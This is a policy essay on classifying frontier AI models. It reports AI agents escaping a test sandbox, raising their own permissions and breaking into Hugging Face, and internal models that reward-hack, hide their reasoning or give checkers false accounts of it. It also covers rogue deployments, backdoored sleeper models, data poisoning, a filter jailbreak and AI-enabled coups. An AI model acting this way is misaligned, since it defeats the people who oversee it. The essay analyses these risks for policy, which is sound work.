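The idea behind this argument comes from Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it is widely available.

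The buffer exists because training the best model of the day gets more expensive each year, while matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government that restricts a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, therefore has to extend its controls to ever cheaper machines, while one that watches only the best models can monitor a few enormous data centres.

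She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She therefore rejects the proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to try to stop the spread indefinitely. She thinks the attempt would fail and would require intrusive surveillance.

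She does favour delay, and values the usual lag of months or years between private models and their open equivalents. She would also use better forecasts to start preparing earlier. Much of what she would do with the time doesn't require a secret model, such as training the people who run water and power systems, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment.

Her argument therefore supports a temporary lag but not a permanent gap. Someone who wants a permanent gap could reply that the strongest model can always defend against weaker ones. Toner accepts that this may work to some extent in some cases, but treats it as one part of using the buffer well. She also warns that the buffer could be too short, for example if a new technique suddenly made already-downloaded models much better at hacking.

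### What early access found

Project Glasswing provides the best evidence of what defenders do with a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, says that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model two versions earlier.

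Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, most of them at six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91 per cent of those checked were real, and 62 per cent deserved the rating. The model had therefore overstated the severity of about three in ten of the real flaws.

Repairs were much slower. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Anthropic notes that the count was early and probably missed some repairs. Still, business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies repairing their own code, while open-source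 fixes depend on volunteers. If so, more volunteers would have helped at least as much as a stronger model.

Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product they describe. The outside reviewers make them more credible, as does the finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. None of the figures measures how many attacks the early access prevented.

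The claims about government systems have much weaker support. *Too hot to handle* (2026), from the partisan outlet Blaze News, cites two of them. The Associated Press reported, based on a single anonymous official, that Mythos had identified weaknesses in sensitive government systems during a test. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency.

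Blaze News notes that the official's account of finding flaws does not mean anyone exploited them. Neither claim, as Blaze News reports it, includes how much access the testers gave the model at the start, which could make an enormous difference. If Warner's version is accurate, it is a very good reason to let the government test its own networks with a model before that model goes on sale, but a weaker reason to keep the model secret after the flaws are fixed.

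### Revenue from the weaker versions

1. Frontier models are very expensive to develop, and customers provide much of the money.
2. A total ban on selling would cut off that money and, in time, the lead itself.
3. Many customers will pay for an older or filtered model.

So the government should classify only the top tier and let companies sell the rest.

Aschenbrenner comes closest to this argument with an analogy to Boeing, which built bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. Today Boeing can sell stealth fighters only to the government but civilian jets to anyone. He uses the analogy to explain how civilian uses would eventually flourish, and expects Congress to fund the project by appropriating trillions of dollars. The revenue argument is a reasonable extension of his analogy, but he does not make it himself.

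Fable 5 is an example of a filtered model that people will pay for. Requests touching on hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation go to the older Opus 4.8, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, so a customer who wants help with accounts would rarely notice. Developers may also lose less by withholding their strongest models than this argument assumes. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says that once models can do the work of software engineers, a company has a strong incentive to use them itself rather than give them to competitors.

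The public tier still has to be worth buying. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* reports that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, already matches the best American models of the previous generation. A company allowed to sell only last year's model would be competing with a model of similar quality that customers can download.

### What has to be true

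The defensive argument works only if defenders can finish repairs within the lag and outsiders don't catch up before it ends. If repairs take longer, attackers get the tool before the flaws are fixed. If outsiders catch up early, the restriction mainly affects the developer's own customers for the rest of the lag.

Software disclosure rules give a rough measure of the time defenders need. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a fix appears if that comes sooner, so that users can update. A flaw found on the first day of a 30-day government review could still be open two months after the review ended. The Economist estimates that China's shortage of chips and American curbs on distillation delay Chinese rivals by "months, or a year at most". If both figures are about right, a lag of three months to a year could help software defenders somewhat,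 but vaccines and disease monitoring usually take longer than that to build up.

The military argument depends on a stronger assumption than the argument for secrecy until repairs are finished, because military secrecy has no such end date. Either outsiders must never catch up, or the top tier must keep improving fast enough to stay ahead of them. Anthropic, which had the lead in May, expected many other companies to soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview.

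## The case for releasing the strongest models

Most people who want the strongest models on general sale build them, invest in them or use them to look for security flaws. Their case took shape in June 2026, when the government first interrupted sales of Fable 5 and then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on the day of the limited launch, said this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, security teams and partners abroad. Some of these complaints are supported by much more evidence than others.

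### Whether the Fable 5 risk was real

The government's letter of 12 June gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood the concern to be a jailbreak. Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, had found a way past some of Fable's filters, and a call from Amazon's chief executive reportedly alarmed the administration. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the filter within days, foreign adversaries could too.

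Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read a copy of the research that Anthropic gave her. The researchers had handed Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model batches of open-source code with known flaws and asked for a security review. Fable refused at first, but through several manual steps the researchers got it to write scripts that test whether a repair works. Such a script, called a proof of concept, triggers a flaw to show that it exists. A defender can run it after a repair to check that the flaw is gone, and an attacker can use it as the starting point for a break-in. Moussouris said defenders do this sort of work every day and that she would not call it a bypass.

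Anthropic added that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack.

Stamos later told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw "any factual basis" for the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. That is an exaggeration, since Amazon's researchers work in the same industry and the company took their finding to the government. The public record is also one-sided, because Anthropic chose Moussouris to assess the research and the government has not published its own evidence.

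Based on the public evidence, the critics have the stronger argument about this finding, but the officials' general fear was more reasonable than their example. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that gives broad access to a model's hacking abilities, and only the filter separates Fable from Mythos.

### Defenders lose the tool

Stamos organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), which called it dangerous to take the best models from defenders while adversaries advance. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers, and that defenders must assume their adversaries already have frontier models or something close.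 That assumption is a sensible precaution, but it isn't evidence that adversaries have such models.

The signatories' claim that losing Fable hurt defenders seems to conflict with their claim that the Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding flaws. They wrote that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese Kimi 2.7 could all reproduce what had alarmed the government. If so, defenders who lost Fable could have used one of those. The two claims can both be true if Fable was better overall and the flagged ability was common. But the signatories also joked about how much security work Fable's filters refused, and the older model that took over those requests stayed on sale throughout. The defenders who lost most were probably the vetted users of Mythos 5, and some of them got that model back after two weeks.

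In July, OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), written by five Democratic senators, says Hugging Face had to investigate the break-in with a Chinese model because the American frontier models refused too much of the work. Filters caused the refusals and no government delay was involved, but the case shows how a weakened public version can hinder a defender during an attack.

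OpenAI also claims that GPT-5.6 Sol helps defenders more than attackers, which would support wide release if it holds in general use. In OpenAI's tests on the code of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI was testing its own product, though, and concedes that the tests can't cover every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools.

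### What withheld sales cost

Frontier developers commit to computing costs years ahead and count on sales to cover much of them, so a company with large commitments can't leave its best product unsold for long. Anthropic has $895.4 billion in these commitments, with about $69.8 billion due in the year from 30 September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*.

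The cost of the June interruption is much less clear, because neither Anthropic nor its customers have published a figure. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) covers the prospectus Anthropic wrote for investors before its stock market listing. In it, the company warned that more restrictions like June's could do "significant reputational harm". Its warning about material revenue losses concerned a separate dispute in February, when Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

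Anthropic's revenue shows no obvious drop from the eighteen-day interruption. The company took in $11.56 billion in the second quarter, which included the interruption, 144 per cent more than in the first. It took in $16.96 billion in the third, as Shetti and Basil report in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*. Second-quarter sales averaged about $127 million a day, so eighteen days of all the company's sales would come to roughly $2.3 billion, or somewhat more because sales were rising. The actual loss must have been a fraction of that, since every other Claude model stayed on sale.

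Anthropic's growth slowed to 47 per cent in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi attributes the slowdown to factors other than the government, including unpopular models, stronger competition, the season and customers' unhappiness about Fable's data rules. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can study and stop jailbreaks, and it had admitted in June that this hurt it with customers. The safeguards that made Fable fit for public sale may have cost Anthropic more business than the government's ban did.

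Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the restrictions "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* and predicted that they would lower the value of AI companies. Investors did press Anthropic to accept a lower valuation before its listing, but Asianet Newsable attributes this to volatile markets, too many bets on AI, opposition to data centres and doubts about when AI spending will pay off.

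The evidence of harm to customers is mostly anecdotal. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) reports that one company sued the government after losing access to Anthropic's models, and its case may eventually produce a figure for the harm. The restriction on GPT-5.6 also covered two cheaper models in the same family. OpenAI says one of them, Terra, performs about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. Restricting Terra therefore made customers wait for a discount on roughly what they could already buy, while doing little for security.

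### Buyers who turn to Chinese models

David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI adviser, made this argument in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, as quoted in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. He thought other countries would not follow American rules if those rules slowed American companies.

The senators argued that a hospital or an allied government that can't predict whether an American model will be available next month will avoid building anything important on it, while Chinese open-weight models are cheap and Washington can't switch them off. As evidence, they wrote that the share price of one Chinese laboratory on an American trade blacklist roughly doubled after the June suspension. Investors may have expected customers to switch, or perhaps they only liked the company's next model,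 but the rise doesn't show that any customer switched.

Usage figures are more relevant. In June, Chinese models held several of the top places on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. But Axios links their rise to customers cutting costs, which would have helped Chinese models even without the June orders. Nobody seems to have counted the customers who left because of the orders, and a customer worried about Fable could also have switched to another American model.

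The senators object mainly to unpredictability. Buyers can plan around a 30-day delay announced in advance, but not around a model that disappears on a Friday evening. Their argument is therefore strong against the June export controls and weaker against a two-tier system with published rules. It becomes strong again if the public tier falls behind the models Chinese companies give away, because predictable access gives buyers little reason to choose a worse model.

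### Officials who choose the customers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but he disliked the government "picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. He had welcomed the June order on the day Trump signed it, saying that it "gets the balance right", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist* (2026). Three weeks later he told his staff that officials would approve access customer by customer.

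The process confused even a company that cooperated. OpenAI had already shared its plan with senior officials when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Altman and warned him not to proceed until more agencies agreed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that companies were unsure which agency was in charge, because the White House had made the request to OpenAI and the Commerce Department had issued the order to Anthropic.

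In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the government would also have to approve the partner lists for Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo, unless approving the customers does not count as approving the release.

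There is good evidence that officials had a say over individual customers, but none that they chose unfairly. If they had, the secrecy would hide it, because OpenAI has not named its first 20 or so partners and nobody has published the criteria. A bank that was left out can't find out why, or whether a competitor got in.

Slightly more evidence supports the suspicion that officials favour some laboratories. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models but not Daybreak, which CyberScoop describes as having similar abilities. Senator Mark Warner, one of the five who signed the letter, pointed to the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and asked whether security was the real motive. But the administration also limited OpenAI's model two weeks later, even though its relations with OpenAI were much warmer.

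Smaller laboratories complain about the unpublished August framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump on 9 September to release it. They ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, a consumer group that usually wants more regulation. They warned that rules shown only to the largest companies could help those companies influence the regulator and entrench their models. Nolan found that even some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

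The smaller companies are right that they can't see the rules. Buyers may come to prefer models that look government-approved, but that is still a guess, and the framework was only five weeks old when the coalition wrote.

### A delay of a few weeks

People who favour holding models back reply that the delays have been short. GPT-5.6 reached the public after about two weeks, and nobody has published evidence that the wait hurt a customer. Attackers would also have gained from earlier release. The signatories of Stamos's letter themselves wrote that AI has made it much easier to find flaws and write attacks that use them, and the volunteers who maintain open-source software were already behind on repairs.

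Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, made a common argument for quick release when he told Axios that laboratories improve so quickly because they constantly overtake one another. If a developer replaces its best model every four months, a 30-day review would use up a quarter of the time each model could be the newest on sale. But if every American laboratory waits equally long, they lose ground only to foreign developers, and a month's delay seems reasonable for fixing the worst flaws first. The stronger worry is that the delay will grow, since the June order sets no limit on how long the trusted partners may have a model to themselves.

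### What the supporters of release would accept

Sacks wants the administration to return to its 2025 strategy, which put innovation first, and warned that the country departs from it "at our peril". But he conceded "some truth" in Anthropic's warnings about what Mythos could do. OpenAI accepts testing and a phased release as temporary steps towards general sale.

Anthropic would give the government the most power, although it had more to complain about than anyone else. In its statement of 12 June, it said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. Brad Carson, who heads a political fund that supports AI safety, also thinks it is proper for the government to recall a dangerous model, but he described the Fable episode to Gold as "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". The senators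 also want a statute, and they asked the administration what notice and appeal a company would get.

Stamos's signatories could not agree on whether AI needs regulation, but they agreed on conditions for any future rules. These include scientific tests designed with outside experts, a democratic process for making the rules, and time for companies to fix problems before being punished.

Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that laboratories might "game" the tests a regulator relies on. A secret test like the NSA's makes that harder, but it also leaves companies unsure what they have to pass. The coalition that wrote to Trump in September left room for the government to keep some portions secret for security reasons, as long as it published the standards and the procedure.

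## The case that a secret top tier is itself a danger

Supporters of secrecy and supporters of release disagree about who should get the strongest models, but a third group worries about the models whether or not they are released. A model that nobody can buy still runs inside a company or a government building, where it can misbehave, be stolen or give a few people a great deal of power. People in this group don't necessarily want wide release. Some want slower development, and some want companies to stop training new models altogether.

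Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, sets out most of the argument in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI system at least as good as the best people at every intellectual task. He used to think openness about such a system would be harmful because it would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does.

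### Models their makers may not control

In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their newest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

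Part of the trouble comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and rewards it for passing tests. As models improve, they get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can mean getting around a safety rule. Researchers used to catch some of this cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models write out less of their reasoning, and some hide it or give the people checking a false account of it.

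Some people want companies to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, which would amount to a company-run secret top tier. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that researchers see risks even in internal testing.

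The sources are anonymous, and Mills does not say how many hold each view. Nobody has published the test results they describe. But in the replies Mills prints, neither company denied that its internal models were hard to control, and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

The attack on Hugging Face in July is better evidence, because OpenAI has admitted it and described how it happened. The company was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, in a setup meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around those controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in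 the software that processes Hugging Face's data, which let the agents run their own code there. They then gave themselves wider permissions and moved through the internal network. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

OpenAI mainly blames a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release this model and had since deactivated and encrypted it. Sol also took part. It was on general sale by then, but customers had a version with its safeguards on. The voluntary review in the June executive order would not have helped, because companies have little reason to submit a model they don't plan to release.

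OpenAI also had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that one of its teams saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the testing. The company's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents also got into other companies' systems. The people best placed to see the problem kept testing for weeks, which makes it harder to trust that a small group of insiders would stop a secret model in time.

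A supporter of classification could answer that OpenAI's test machines shared infrastructure through which the models found a way out, while the copy of o3 at Los Alamos runs on a network with no internet connection. That isolation is a good safeguard for a model that only reads documents or runs physics calculations, but a weaker one for the work that makes a top-tier model most valuable. A model that searches a bank's network for flaws has to connect to that network, and one that helps build its successor needs access to the code and training data. A misbehaving model could also do serious damage without leaving a classified network.

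A few months earlier, METR, an outside research organisation that tests AI models, had examined the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. The agents could not yet have made one very hard to stop, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

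The companies' usual safety testing was designed for dangers that arise after a product is sold. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that carmakers crash-test a car before sale because the main danger is to the buyer, whereas an AI model can do harm before it has any buyers.

### Theft and sabotage

In a 2025 article for AI Frontiers, Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney made the security argument, which starts from the same facts as Aschenbrenner's case for guarded sites. A rival who wants to catch up with the leaders has to steal a model while it is still internal, since one stolen after release is already months old. Internal models are therefore the best targets, and Acharya and Delaney doubted that companies were protecting them well enough.

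A scale from RAND has five levels of security for AI developers. The first keeps out hobbyists, and the fifth should withstand the most capable states, with measures like those that protect nuclear weapons. In its documentation for Gemini 2.5, Google described its security as in line with the second level. In 2023 a hacker with no known link to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a member of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

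Neither incident involved the theft of a frontier model's weights, and a lot has changed since August 2025. Anthropic, for example, has since delayed a training run to protect its weights better. But the two cases show that a leak may require little skill or malice, and the second began with someone who worked for the government.

Acharya and Delaney also worry about sabotage, which may be harder to notice than theft. A saboteur who gets into a company could tamper with a model during development. In a 2023 study, researchers manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 poisoned examples to its training data. In 2024, other researchers built models that passed every safety test and then misbehaved when they met a particular trigger. If a company uses a corrupted model to help train the next one, the fault may pass to every later model. Millions of customers might notice odd behaviour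 that a secret model's few users would miss, though a well-chosen trigger could escape the customers too.

Acharya and Delaney argue that market pressure won't fix this. The highest level of security costs more than any single company can afford, and working on isolated networks slows research. Companies also gain little from security work that helps their rivals just as much, such as fixing open-source code they all use. Acharya and Delaney therefore want the government to share its expertise and to see much more of what companies keep internal.

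A classified model could still be stolen, even though a government site might well be harder to break into than a company's office. Kokotajlo points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If the same thing happened to a top-tier model, the thief would have it while everyone outside the tier was still defending themselves with weaker ones.

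### A few people with the only copy

A leader who wants to take over a country, or just to ignore its laws, needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse an order, and a civil servant who sees something illegal can tell a newspaper. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, examines what happens when AI can do those people's jobs.

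"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI project could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army or the government later relies on. Or a few officials or executives could be the only people with access to a model that is much better than any human at hacking, planning, persuasion and designing weapons.

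A classified tier matters most for that last route. The group would get the work of thousands of experts without having to hire or persuade any of them. Its opponents would have no comparable model to help them detect what it was doing or defend themselves. The group could use each success, such as breaking into a rival's communications, to make the next one easier, until it no longer needed the cooperation of the people who might have stopped it.

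This argument depends on a large gap between the secret and public models, and no such gap existed in 2026. The 20 or so partners who had GPT-5.6 two weeks early could not have used it to overthrow a government. The argument gets stronger if AI speeds up AI research and the leader's advantage grows.

Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically have a capability for three to nine months before announcing it, and he expects the leaders of an AGI project to try to hide theirs for longer. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for judging whether the system could be trusted. They and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would have to decide, among other things, whether security staff may use the model to find leakers and which side it should take if the company and the government come into conflict.

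Kokotajlo thinks a company would involve the President early. A president who learned about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew would treat the whistleblower as a traitor. Kokotajlo doesn't assume that anyone starts with bad intentions. People who had made reckless decisions might fear being put on trial if they gave up their power, and ask the AI how to avoid it. This is speculation, and he says he is not confident in it.

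Several of the remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups* would work inside a classified tier. Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup, protect them against tampering, and let cleared auditors check them for hidden loyalties. The report also recommends that developers share their strongest systems with several independent bodies and be more open about what those systems can do. Classification conflicts directly with that openness. In principle, developers could still share the systems with cleared staff in Congress or at a rival company, but officials responsible for preventing leaks will want to limit how many people have access. The report also advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, which becomes impossible if the leading companies merge into one project, as Aschenbrenner predicts.

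### What outsiders can't see

People outside the top tier judge AI by the models they can use. If those are months behind, voters and legislators will underestimate the technology, and so will a hospital deciding how much to spend on security. In its 2025 primer *AI Behind Closed Doors*, the testing group Apollo Research expects developers to use their most advanced future systems internally first, which would make this lag normal.

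The public gets some idea of what unreleased models can do, but companies choose which results to announce and have less reason to publicise failures. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped with proofs for hundreds of other problems. By contrast, OpenAI published its account of the May escapes only at the end of August, after the attack had forced it to address them.

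Secrecy also leaves fewer people to study a model's faults. Kokotajlo estimates that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking whether the strongest systems are safe. That range is too wide to be very useful, but openness does seem likely to increase the effort, since most academic researchers have no access to internal models.

The American government has become less open about its own testing. The Commerce Department's small AI testing centre has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The centre has no permanent leader and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and attention,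 while critics fear officials will soften its findings to suit the industry.

The White House has also declined to give Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, key documents about the August testing framework, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If officials won't publish the rules for testing commercial models, they are unlikely to say much about a classified model.

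Legislators are partly relying on leaks. After Mills's article appeared, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*.

### Clearances, audits and published summaries

Defenders of a secret top tier can answer that more people could get clearances, so that members of Congress and outside scientists could examine the models without the public seeing them. Kokotajlo expects the White House to resist this, because every extra expert might leak.

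One of Kokotajlo's own examples partly supports the other side. Before the first atomic test, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that it would set fire to the atmosphere. Their colleagues did the calculations in secret and correctly concluded that it wouldn't. Kokotajlo replies that the physicists had equations to work with, while nobody can yet calculate what goals a model will acquire in training. Cleared reviewers also risk prosecution if they warn the public after their superiors ignore them.

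METR's pilot is the best evidence that audits can work. All four companies gave it access to their strongest internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Outsiders can also find things insiders miss. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses nobody had known about.

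But the audits were voluntary, and METR acknowledges that this limited them. Any company could have dropped out silently before it approved the use of its information. Companies could also remove non-public details about themselves, and METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly support and didn't consider central. METR needs good relations with the companies to get access. A law could make audits compulsory, but if the government itself held the model, a government auditor would be checking its own employer.

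Having several holders instead of one is the best answer to the argument about power. This is roughly the situation now, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have strong internal models and none can be sure of being far ahead. A classified tier could preserve this by leaving the companies separate. But having several holders does not answer the argument about control, and each additional holder is one more place from which a model could escape or be stolen.

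Kokotajlo wants companies to post their internal test scores once a model passes a certain level, publish their reasons for thinking it safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access. Charnock and colleagues ask for less. They want companies to tell the public in general terms what their internal models can do and what they are used for, and to give regulators and trusted outside reviewers the sensitive details, such as how much the models do without human direction. California already requires developers to send it quarterly summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify what information about the models the summaries should contain.

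Even a summary could help a rival. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal work, its competitors might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore give figures like that only to regulators or to outside reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements. Kokotajlo thinks people exaggerate the risk of disclosure, because foreign governments will learn most of this information by spying.

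Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos Preview, including its jump in hacking ability, without putting the model on general sale. A government could similarly classify a model's weights and publish its scores, if it was willing to admit that the model existed. That would help hospitals and legislators prepare. Researchers would gain much less, because they can't look for a hidden loyalty or a poisoned training example using only scores.

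## Satellite imagery and the effect of foreign supply

People who want the strongest models on sale argue that limiting American companies does little good once foreign companies sell something equivalent. The history of satellite imagery offers a way to test this argument. The United States runs classified spy satellites, and for decades it has capped the sharpness of the images American companies may sell. Because the cap is a number, anyone can work out when foreign sellers reached it and how long officials took to react.

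### What one pixel covers

Regulators measure sharpness by ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. A smaller number means a sharper picture, and halving it puts four times as many pixels on the same object. The table uses a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, seen from straight above.

| Ground sample distance | Pixels on the car | What an analyst can roughly make out |
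| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 m | 2 | Buildings, roads and farmland, with the car as a speck |
| 1 m | 8 | The car as a small smudge |
| 50 cm | 32 | The car's outline, small structures, holes in the ground |
| 30 cm | 90 | The car's shape, often enough to tell it from a small truck |

The archaeologists Zerbini and Fradley report in *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine* that they could record new buildings and spreading farmland with 2-metre images, but needed a resolution finer than one metre to see looters' pits. Nobody can recognise a person at any of these resolutions. In Marks's *Satellite Firms Want Rules Eased for Intel-Quality Images*, Walter Scott, the founder of the satellite company DigitalGlobe, says people look like "blobs" even at 20 centimetres.

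### From 10 metres to 25 centimetres

The United States launched Landsat, a civilian satellite that photographs land, in 1972. Officials at first limited Landsat and any commercial successors to a resolution of about 10 metres (Richelson, 2012, *Commercial Satellite Imagery and National Security*). The KH-7, an American spy satellite of the mid-1960s, had already taken pictures at 0.6 metres.

Foreign sellers soon reached the public limit. France launched its SPOT satellite in 1986 and sold pictures with a resolution of 10 metres, and within a few years the Soviet Union was selling some from its military satellites at about 6 metres. The Pentagon used French pictures in its public reports on Soviet forces because it could publish them without revealing anything secret.

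A 1992 law opened the way for private companies to get licences for imaging satellites. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, handles the licences. In March 1994 President Clinton signed a directive that allowed much sharper commercial pictures, and a White House memo gave the spread of foreign satellites as one reason. In September 1999 the American company Space Imaging launched IKONOS, which took pictures with a resolution of 0.82 metres. The public could now buy pictures close in sharpness to those the KH-7 had taken more than thirty years earlier.

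The Commerce Department set a new limit of 50 centimetres in 2000. Marks points out that the best commercial camera then had a resolution of only 80 centimetres, so the limit did not constrain companies at first. Once their cameras improved past the limit, they had to blur the pictures they sold on the open market, and could sell the full-resolution versions only to a handful of American defence and intelligence agencies. The arrangement resembles Anthropic's with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where both versions are based on one product.

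A 2003 presidential directive set out the government's power to do this. *Updating National Policy on Commercial Remote Sensing* (Vedda, 2017), a paper for a nonprofit that does research for the government, quotes the passage, which let officials reserve the "best resolution, most timely delivery" for the government and recipients it approved. The phrase about delivery allowed officials to delay the images other buyers received as well as limit their resolution. Some accounts also describe a 24-hour wait before companies could sell their sharpest pictures, but this is unconfirmed, and the delays of 2026 are much better documented.

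After the attacks of September 2001, the government instead bought all of IKONOS's capacity to photograph Afghanistan, so that nobody else could have the pictures without its approval. This was possible because there were so few sellers. Vedda writes that in the early 2000s the only commercial satellites with a resolution of around 1 metre were American.

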